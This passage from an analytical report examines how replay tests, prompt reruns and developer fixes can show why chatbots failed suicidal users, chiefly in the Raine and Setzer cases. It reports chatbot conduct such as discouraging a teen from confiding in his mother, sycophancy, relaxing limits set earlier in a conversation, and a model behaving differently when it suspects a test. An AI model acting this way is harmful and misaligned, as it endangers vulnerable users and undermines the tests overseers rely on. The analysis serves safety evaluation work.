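Anthropic later made its scoring stricter. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, gives Opus 4.6 a score of 64% on synthetic conversations, down from 82% in the original Opus 4.6 report. The summary attributes the stricter scoring to concerns about referrals and the chatbot's role that arose with Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 94%.

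Comparing scores from different reports can therefore produce false trends. Opus 4.1 scored 56% on synthetic conversations in December 2025, and Fable 5.1 scored 60% without a system prompt in September 2026. The test changed in between, so the small difference doesn't mean that Claude barely improved. Measuring the improvement would require running both models on the current test.

More recent evidence on replays is hard to find. Anthropic gives results for single messages and simulated users in the suicide and self-harm section of its Fable 5.1 report, but none for continuing real conversations. Its public summaries of the Claude 5.5 models don't include a replay score either (Anthropic, 2026). The company may still run the test internally. The results would be useful because Anthropic's reviewers found, across several kinds of harmful request, that the model behind Fable 5.1 sometimes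 relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation.

### OpenAI's long conversations

OpenAI reported a similar-sounding test on October 27, 2025, two months after conceding that its safety training could weaken in long exchanges. It built a set of long conversations "based on real-world scenarios", choosing ones more likely to produce a failure, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them.

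This may not have been a replay, because "based on" could mean real transcripts, edited transcripts or new conversations that staff wrote after reading about real cases. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number or length of the conversations, identify who wrote the chatbot's earlier turns or include a percentage for any older model. Its chart caption describes conversations in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. A test limited to such requests would miss many of the failures alleged in Adam Raine's case, including the advice not to confide in his mother.

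It also matters whether "95% reliable" refers to conversations or individual replies. If 95% of conversations contained no bad reply, the result is strong. But if the figure means that 95% of replies were acceptable, and failures were independent, only about 13% of 40-reply conversations would contain no bad reply. In practice, bad replies tend to cluster, so the share would be higher than 13%, but still far below 95%.

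OpenAI also tested the updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated scorer judged that 91% of its replies followed the company's rules, up from 77% for the version released in August. In a separate test, clinicians compared 630 replies and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. That is good evidence of improvement, but OpenAI left out the underlying rates, so the 52% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to about 19%, or from 10% to about 5%.

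### Reruns of public prompts

Outsiders have mostly had to rely on rerunning prompts. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's October 2025 comparison, 53% of GPT-5's replies and 43% of GPT-4o's were harmful. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the center sent each model 120 prompts, so the difference is about 12 replies. Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that GPT-5 did especially badly on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

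Running GPT-4o again was the right decision, because comparing GPT-5's new score with GPT-4o's old one would have shown no difference between the models. In the center's *Fake Friend* audit two months earlier, GPT-4o's replies had been harmful 53% of the time. The audits used different numbers of prompts and repetitions, which may explain why GPT-4o's score changed.

The center blamed OpenAI's switch to "safe completion" in training GPT-5, an approach that tries to give a safe answer where an older model might have refused. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarizes the center's argument that this works less well than refusal did. That could be true, but GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, and only OpenAI could isolate the effect by training the same model with each approach and comparing the results.

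In January 2026, Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Ash's maker, reran RAND's questions and some of the center's prompts on three versions of GPT-5 and on Ash. The table adds their measures to the harmful-reply rates already discussed.

| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers to all 30 RAND questions | 54% | 68% | 60% | 11% |
| Direct answers to the five high-risk RAND questions | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
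| Replies on suicide and self-harm that invited the user to continue | 20% | 44% | 90% | 1% |
| Replies on eating disorders that invited the user to continue | 65% | 77% | 91% | 5% |

Newer versions were not always safer. GPT-5.1 answered far more of the high-risk questions directly than GPT-5 had, and GPT-5.2 reversed only part of the increase. Both prompt sets were public by then, so OpenAI could have trained its models on them, but any such training did not prevent the increase in GPT-5.1.

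Invitations to continue became more common with every version, but they are harder to judge. The percentages include both offers to keep listening to a suicidal user, which may be good practice, and offers to produce another restrictive meal plan, which are dangerous.

The two teams also got very different results for GPT-5. The center found harmful replies 53% of the time, whereas Stamatis and colleagues' rates for the same three topics average about 20%. According to Quinn's headline, GPT-5 encouraged further conversation in 99% of cases, but the later study found rates between 20% and 65%. The teams used different selections of prompts and different scorers, and they may have tested different versions of GPT-5. Such a large gap between two tests of one model is a good reason to distrust small differences between models tested by different teams.

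### What a successful replay shows

If a newer model handles the old conversation well, the failure was correctable, and the transcript contained enough evidence for a chatbot to respond appropriately despite the earlier bad replies in it. This weakens the excuse that nobody could have recognized the danger from the text.

Success on a newer model doesn't identify the layer at fault in the original conversation. The newer model may have abilities that the old one lacked, or the same abilities with better training or a better specification, so the 2024 failure could equally have come from a missing capability or a bad disposition. If the investigator also used the current system prompt, the improvement may have come from the operator's instructions.

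Testing each model with each system prompt helps separate the effects of the model from those of the prompt. If the old model does well with the new prompt, it had the capability and its old instructions were part of the problem. If it fails with both prompts while the new model succeeds with both, the important change was in the model. Giving the old model a short clinical protocol would then help show whether it lacked the capability or tended not to use it.

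A failed replay is also ambiguous. The new model may have the same fault, or it may have followed bad replies in the transcript that it would never have written itself. Starting the replay just before the first bad reply helps to tell these apart.

### Confounds

The most serious problem is that old models get retired. Unless OpenAI has kept the right version of GPT-4o, nobody can measure how often it would have failed at the same point in the conversation. Without that rate for comparison, readers could mistake the 70% in the invented example above for progress.

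A newer model may also have learned about the case. News reports and court filings have quoted Adam Raine's conversations since August 2025, and Claude Fable 5.1's training data extend to June 2026. A model that recognizes the conversation might respond well because it has read about the outcome. Private conversations can have the same problem. Anthropic took its replay conversations from user feedback, and it says the training data for some recent models may include user data from feedback, though it is not known whether any of the replay conversations were included. Investigators can change the names and incidental details, paraphrase the messages and see whether the score falls. A better check is to include similar conversations that nobody has published or used in training.

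The earlier replies come from another model, with its own style and habits. They may make the new model more likely to behave the same way, as Anthropic expects, but the sudden change of style might also make the bad replies easier to reject. Models differ in how strongly such turns influence them. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was more likely than other recent Claude models to continue earlier turns in which it appeared to have misbehaved. Two models that are equally safe in their own conversations could therefore get different replay scores. Rewriting the old replies in the new model's style, while keeping their content, would show how much the style affects the scores.

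A model might also behave better because it suspects a test. A transcript full of invented names and missing passages could look more like a test than a normal chat. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was somewhat more likely than many earlier models to consider that it might be being tested. Attempts to suppress this suspicion didn't change its behavior dramatically. That is reassuring, but the experiments weren't about suicide.

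The app around the model has usually changed too, and may now include banners, age checks, parental alerts or the routing of sensitive chats to another model. Ordinary users generally can't insert old chatbot replies into an app's history, so outsiders have to use an API, which leaves those protections out. Pasting the whole transcript into one message in the app works poorly, because the model treats it as a document about somebody else's conversation and may criticize replies it would otherwise have built on. The company can avoid both problems by restoring the conversation inside a test copy of its app.

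### Has anyone replayed the Raine or Setzer conversations?

Nobody appears to have published a replay of either case as of December 2026. OpenAI doesn't say whether its "real-world scenarios" included Adam Raine's chats. The company could run the test with his full history, and the family's lawyers could run a version with the account data they have. Either side would need an independent group to choose where to cut the conversations and to score the replies, since both have a strong interest in the result.

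Outsiders could give a current model the excerpts in the Raines' complaint, but the result would mean little. The excerpts are selective, so a model might respond well because the warning signs are more concentrated than they were in the original conversations with ChatGPT.

Sewell Setzer's conversations would be even harder to replay. Besides the doubts about edited replies, the character's full instructions and any memory notes are not public, and the settlement makes a court less likely to order Character.AI to produce them. With the company's logs, investigators could give its current model the conversation in which the character asked about a plan, once with the Daenerys persona and once without. They could also replay the final exchange with and without the earlier conversations, to see whether a newer model needs that history to recognize what "coming home" might mean.

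## Reading developers' fixes as evidence of the cause

A company's fix is some evidence of what caused a failure, because the company can read logs that outsiders can't and will rarely spend money on a part it believes was working. Without a replay, people tend to treat the fix as proof. If OpenAI retrained its model, they conclude that the model was at fault, and if it added alerts for parents, they blame the lack of alerts. But a company can add a safeguard that reduces future harm without addressing what caused the original failure, so the fix alone doesn't establish the cause.

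A fix shows which layer a company could change and thought worth changing. It may compensate for a fault in a different layer or respond to legal and public pressure. L.A. Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) describes California's Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, which will require crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance from July 2027. Companies will therefore need these features whatever their engineers think caused the failures.

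The least informative fix is to turn everything off. NEDA's shutdown of Tessa would have stopped the diet advice whichever part had produced it.

### OpenAI's admissions of August 2025

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted to a fault in its model, whose safety training can degrade in long conversations, and another in the system around it, whose classifiers underestimate severity. It said it was strengthening the safety training and tuning the classifiers' thresholds.

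In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that it had historically specified "a single ideal model behavior for all of our users" and only later began to add protections for users it knew were under 18. A model could have followed that earlier specification perfectly and still treated a 16-year-old like an adult.

The classifier explanation fits poorly with the flags alleged in Raine. If a classifier scored 23 messages above 90% for self-harm while Adam was alive, it didn't underestimate the risk in those messages. A lower threshold would have added flags to the 377, which apparently led to no contact with his parents.

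Both accounts could still be true. OpenAI was explaining why it had failed to block content, which mostly means the chatbot's replies, whereas the lawyers' scores seem to be for Adam's messages. A classifier might give a user's message a high score and the reply a low one. Better thresholds would then block more bad replies, but OpenAI would still have to decide what to do when a user's message scores high.

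OpenAI had already decided to have people review threats to others and, if necessary, refer them to the police. Not referring self-harm cases to the police may have been sensible, since a police visit can frighten a suicidal person, but it was a design choice. Five weeks later, OpenAI had reviewers checking teenagers' self-harm flags and contacting parents. The speed of that change suggests that no technical obstacle had prevented it earlier.

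OpenAI still treats threats to others differently from self-harm. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company notifies the police of imminent and credible threats to others, while for self-harm it describes de-escalation, crisis resources and alerts to parents. In October 2026 OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats with users who seem fixated on violence, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. The Raines' lawyers argue that ChatGPT could have ended Adam's conversations too. The new feature supports their claim that this was feasible, but cutting off a suicidal user might do harm, and OpenAI's rules were that its models should stay in the conversation.

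### What the October 2025 retraining suggests

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI replaced the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model. Compliance with its rules in hard conversations about suicide and self-harm rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of about 61%:

(23 − 9) / 23 ≈ 0.61

OpenAI estimated a similar reduction, 65%, in real traffic. But it had introduced other safeguards over the same period, so the reduction can't be attributed to the retraining alone.

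Only seven weeks separated the two versions. OpenAI describes the work as post-training, which means further training of an existing model. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a gain from such a short round of training suggests a latent capability. The August model probably already had most of the skills it needed for the better replies, and the retraining made it use them more often.

Other scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) support this reading. The October model answered 44% of short factual questions correctly, down from its predecessor's 46%, so the update had not made it more knowledgeable in general. Yet its score for avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance rose from 51% to 98%, and its score on conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or delusions rose from 27% to 93%. The more likely explanation is that OpenAI had not trained for these behaviors before,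 since it had only just written the tests for them. A model is unlikely to have acquired that much clinical understanding in seven weeks. The gain on suicide was smaller, perhaps because OpenAI had been training its models on that subject since 2023.

This would mean the failures came mainly from the model's disposition, though the specification may have contributed. Around the same time, OpenAI revised its Model Spec to tell its models to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. The company says this only made a longstanding goal more explicit. If the earlier wording left trainers unsure whether such signs mattered, the old model may have been following its rules when it did not act on some of them.

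The case for latent capability is also incomplete. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI, some by writing ideal replies, but the company hasn't said how many examples it used. A few hundred would mostly have brought out skills the model already had, while a very large set could have taught it to recognize signs it used to miss. The improvement also doesn't explain why 9% of replies still failed. Some of those may have needed an ability the model lacked.

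### Why OpenAI's own test can't settle it

OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the conversations and built the automated grader. It also based its tests on cases that its existing models handled badly, which favors any replacement. If two models each fail on 10% of conversations, but on different ones, a test made from the first model's failures will make the second look much safer. OpenAI's other tests of the same update showed smaller gains. Failures fell by 47% when users expressed an intention to harm themselves and by 44% when they asked for instructions.

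A developer's tests can also miss a fault. OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations of the sycophantic GPT-4o update "generally looked good" before release in April 2025.

Outsiders sometimes infer more from these scores than they support. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses OpenAI's results to estimate that ChatGPT responded badly to users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. These estimates rest on simplifying assumptions and on deliberately hard cases whose error rates OpenAI says don't represent ordinary traffic, so they aren't a record of real conversations.

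Independent tests mostly support OpenAI's reports of improvement. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published an evaluation of 77 model variants from several developers in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. Developers may have trained hardest on the cases that appear in lawsuits and news reports. But newer models aren't always safer. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's prompts, though OpenAI said that test didn't reflect its October improvements.

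*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) raises a doubt about the long-conversation explanation. In a simulated chat with a distressed 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o failed to recognize the crisis in two of five runs, during the second and third turns. Its average score for detecting the crisis was 3.6 out of 10 at that point, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. The size of the gap is uncertain because these results come from one scenario with five runs per model. But a failure at turn two can't be caused by the length of the conversation. GPT-4o recognized the crisis in the other three runs, which suggests that it can detect the crisis but does so unreliably.

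OpenAI has since reported that its newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of replies in extended simulations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Even at 99%, about a third of 40-reply conversations would contain at least one failure if failures were independent.

Outsiders can at least rerun one of OpenAI's newer tests. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* points out that OpenAI used its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader. Other researchers can substitute a different one. The models still had trouble asking for context and judging urgency. ChatGPT may also have misjudged urgency in its last reply to Adam Raine.

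### Rerouting and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI also changed which model answers some conversations. On September 2, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon pass some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply. On September 28, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that testing had begun and that the switch was temporary and applied message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025).

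OpenAI chose reasoning models for these conversations because, it said, they apply safety guidelines more consistently. This implies that it trusted some of its other models less in a crisis. But by October the extra reasoning no longer seemed essential. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says that when a user had selected a non-reasoning model, the router would send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model OpenAI had just retrained.

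Rerouting is an example of one layer compensating for another. The product sent conversations to a different model when it detected distress, but GPT-4o's tendencies stayed the same. If the detector missed a hint, the user still got GPT-4o's reply.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether on February 13, 2026. It gave low demand as the reason, with only 0.1% of users choosing the model each day, and said newer models had gained the qualities people liked in it (OpenAI, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, cited people briefed on the decision who said that officials had told internal meetings they were dropping GPT-4o partly because its potential for harm was difficult to contain.

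If this account is right, it is the best evidence from any of OpenAI's fixes that the model had a bad disposition, because the company had already tried to work around the model and wasn't satisfied. The sources are anonymous, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said publicly in October 2025 that GPT-4o was "causing some users harm". According to the article, GPT-4o was also still sycophantic after OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update and went back to a March version. That makes it more plausible that ChatGPT was already sycophantic before Adam Raine died, which OpenAI's admission about the April update can't establish.

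The retirement has other possible explanations, including lawsuits and the cost of maintaining an old model for few users. The trait that OpenAI found hard to contain may also have helped people. One user, Brandon Estrella, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the model would still be available through the API, so other companies could keep building products on it.

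### Alerts, age prediction and trusted contacts

OpenAI introduced parental controls on September 29, 2025. A parent and a teenager have to link their accounts, and the teenager can refuse. If automated systems then detect possible self-harm, trained staff review the situation and contact the parent if they see signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says this will cause some false alarms but is better than staying silent.

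These alerts don't change the model's reply to the teenager. They suggest that OpenAI saw a gap in escalation, but they would be useful even if the model were the main problem, since no model will respond well every time.

Whether the alerts work is still in dispute. The Youth AI Safety Institute's newly linked accounts produced no alerts, but its broader testing produced four, three about suicide or self-harm and one about an eating disorder, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). After the tests, OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for three hours before alerts can arrive, but the institute says this can't explain all the missing alerts.

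OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the next change on January 20, and said ChatGPT would use the safer settings when it wasn't confident of a user's age. But when the institute's testers said they were 13 on accounts registered as adults, they still got the adult version. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had strengthened the system.

Adding age prediction as a fix implies that OpenAI didn't know which users were minors. That is doubtful in the Raine case, because the family alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age as 16. If so, OpenAI had his age but lacked a rule for using it.

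The trusted-contact feature, introduced on May 7, 2026, extended alerts to cover adults who choose a contact in advance. Like the parental alerts, it can work even when the model's reply is terrible, so its introduction is weak evidence of why a reply went wrong.

ChatGPT for Teens, launched that August, is a better test of the product layer because the institute ran the same prompts before and after the launch. Three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of the institute's mental-health prompts needed a crisis response. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33% of them before the launch and 23% after. References to a specific medical or mental-health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

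Teen mode is not a separate model, so the product layer may have made referrals rarer. But OpenAI revised its rules for users under 18 at the same time and could have updated the underlying model between the two rounds. Some replies also got better. In one, ChatGPT recognized dangerous physical symptoms after purging and advised the user to tell their mother and see a pediatrician. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute, so a bias against the company is less likely.

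### How safety summaries supply missing context

On May 14, 2026, OpenAI described a fix for a problem that retraining alone can't solve. Even an excellent model can't respond to a disclosure in an earlier chat if the service doesn't pass it on. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains how safety summaries do this:

1. A model trained for safety reasoning identifies context in an earlier conversation that could matter in a rare, high-risk situation.
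2. It writes a short, factual note, which the service keeps for a limited time and separately from the general memory feature.
3. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern to which the note is relevant, the service makes the note available to ChatGPT.
4. ChatGPT, which OpenAI has also trained to use such notes, can then de-escalate, withhold details or suggest something safer.

A weakness of the third step is that the service has to identify a note as relevant even though the later request may look harmless without it. OpenAI doesn't explain how the service does this.

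In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate conversations, the latter on GPT-5.5 Instant. The company didn't publish the starting rates, but the rate in long conversations must have been 67% or lower, because a 50% increase from anything higher would take it past 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the rate started at 50% or lower. Either way, ChatGPT gave an unsafe or otherwise unintended response in at least a third of these long test conversations before the change.

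That is surprising given OpenAI's estimate of over 95% reliability the previous October, but the tests probably measured different skills. A model could easily do well on the October test, which covered requests for instructions, and badly on the May test, which covered requests whose meaning depended on earlier messages.

The 50% gain is also weak evidence that missing context had been the problem. Within one conversation, the earlier messages normally reach the model unless the service has shortened them. OpenAI had also updated its policies and training, which may explain most of that gain. The 39% gain across conversations is more relevant, but it too reflects both the notes and training in how to use them.

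OpenAI scored the summaries at 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a false summary might make ChatGPT wrongly treat a user as suicidal in later chats, and one that understated a plan might make it underestimate the risk. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI doesn't mention eating disorders.

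Missing context can't explain every failure in the lawsuits. On Adam Raine's last night, ChatGPT allegedly referred to the date he had given for his suicide, so it had at least some of his history. Safety summaries fit Mathias Habib's case better. He allegedly made a disclosure in March, and the model allegedly helped him schedule a post in April. If nothing from the March disclosure reached the model in April, a safety summary might have connected the two chats, but OpenAI announced the feature three weeks after his death.

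### What Character.AI conceded

Character.AI first tried milder measures. On the day Garcia sued in October 2024, it introduced changes to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It also released a safer version of its chat for teenagers that year.

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company was also launching a new age-assurance system. Until the deadline, minors could chat for no more than two hours a day. *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025) notes that the ban also covered the safer teen version.

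Withdrawing the teen version is more revealing than the ban itself, because it suggests that after about a year Character.AI either couldn't make open-ended chat safe enough for minors or didn't think the effort worthwhile. In the statement Boyle quotes, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. The American Bazaar quotes it calling the ban "the right thing to do" in view of questions about how teenagers use the technology. The company did not say that its model was faulty. Its concession concerns a product and its audience, and would make equal sense if the cause were the model's training, the personas or weak supervision.

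The ban doesn't protect adults, and it depends on identifying minors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports early doubts about the age checks. Liao and colleagues still found serious failures in most of their 2026 conversations with Character.AI's characters, so the ban had kept many children away from the behavior without removing it.

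Taking the characters away could also cause harm. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports a bioethics professor's warning that teenagers attached to the characters might be at risk of self-harm or suicide when they lost access. Character.AI phased in the ban.

### Fixes, causes and tests

| Fix | Layer changed | Cause it suggests | Rival explanation | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
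| Classifier tuning, from August 2025 | Filters | The classifier underestimated severity | It detected the danger, but nothing effective followed | None known |
| Rerouting, from September 2025 | Choice of model | The selected model responded less safely | Rerouting was quicker than repairing GPT-4o | None that isolates it |
| Parental alerts, September 2025 | Escalation | Nobody outside the chat knew | The replies were the main fault | Mostly no alerts in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, which OpenAI disputes |
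| Retraining, October 2025 | Model | Disposition | New skills, clearer rules or a favorable test | Transluce found newer models better in obvious crises but did not isolate this update |
| Ban on open-ended chat for minors at Character.AI, November 2025 | Access | Open-ended characters were unsafe for minors | Lawsuits and regulators made it too costly | None known of the age checks |
| Age prediction, January 2026 | Access and settings | The service didn't recognize minors | It knew some users' ages but didn't act on them | Adult-registered accounts never switched in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests |
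| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | Choice of model | A disposition that was hard to contain | Low use, cost or lawsuits | *Empathy Is Not What Changed* found worse crisis detection than in GPT-5-mini |
| Trusted contact, May 2026 | Escalation | Adults had no equivalent of parental alerts | The replies were the main fault | None known |
| Safety summaries, May 2026 | Context, with retraining | Earlier warning signs didn't reach the model | The retraining produced the gain | None known |

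Independent tests can rarely isolate the effect of a single fix because the companies made many changes close together. By March 2026, OpenAI had retrained ChatGPT, added rerouting, parental controls and age prediction, and removed GPT-4o. When Cantor and colleagues tested ChatGPT that month, its refusals of the riskiest questions probably came mainly from the model. The test used no teen accounts, parental alerts or long histories, so it couldn't measure most of what OpenAI had added around the model.

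OpenAI could separate the effects by adding one fix at a time to the version that failed. To test safety summaries, it could take a later chat in which the old model failed and have that model generate the reply 100 times with an accurate note about the earlier disclosure and 100 times without it. If the note greatly improved the replies, that would show that the old model had mainly lacked context. If the note improved only the retrained model's replies, the problem would lie in the old model's disposition or ability to use the context.
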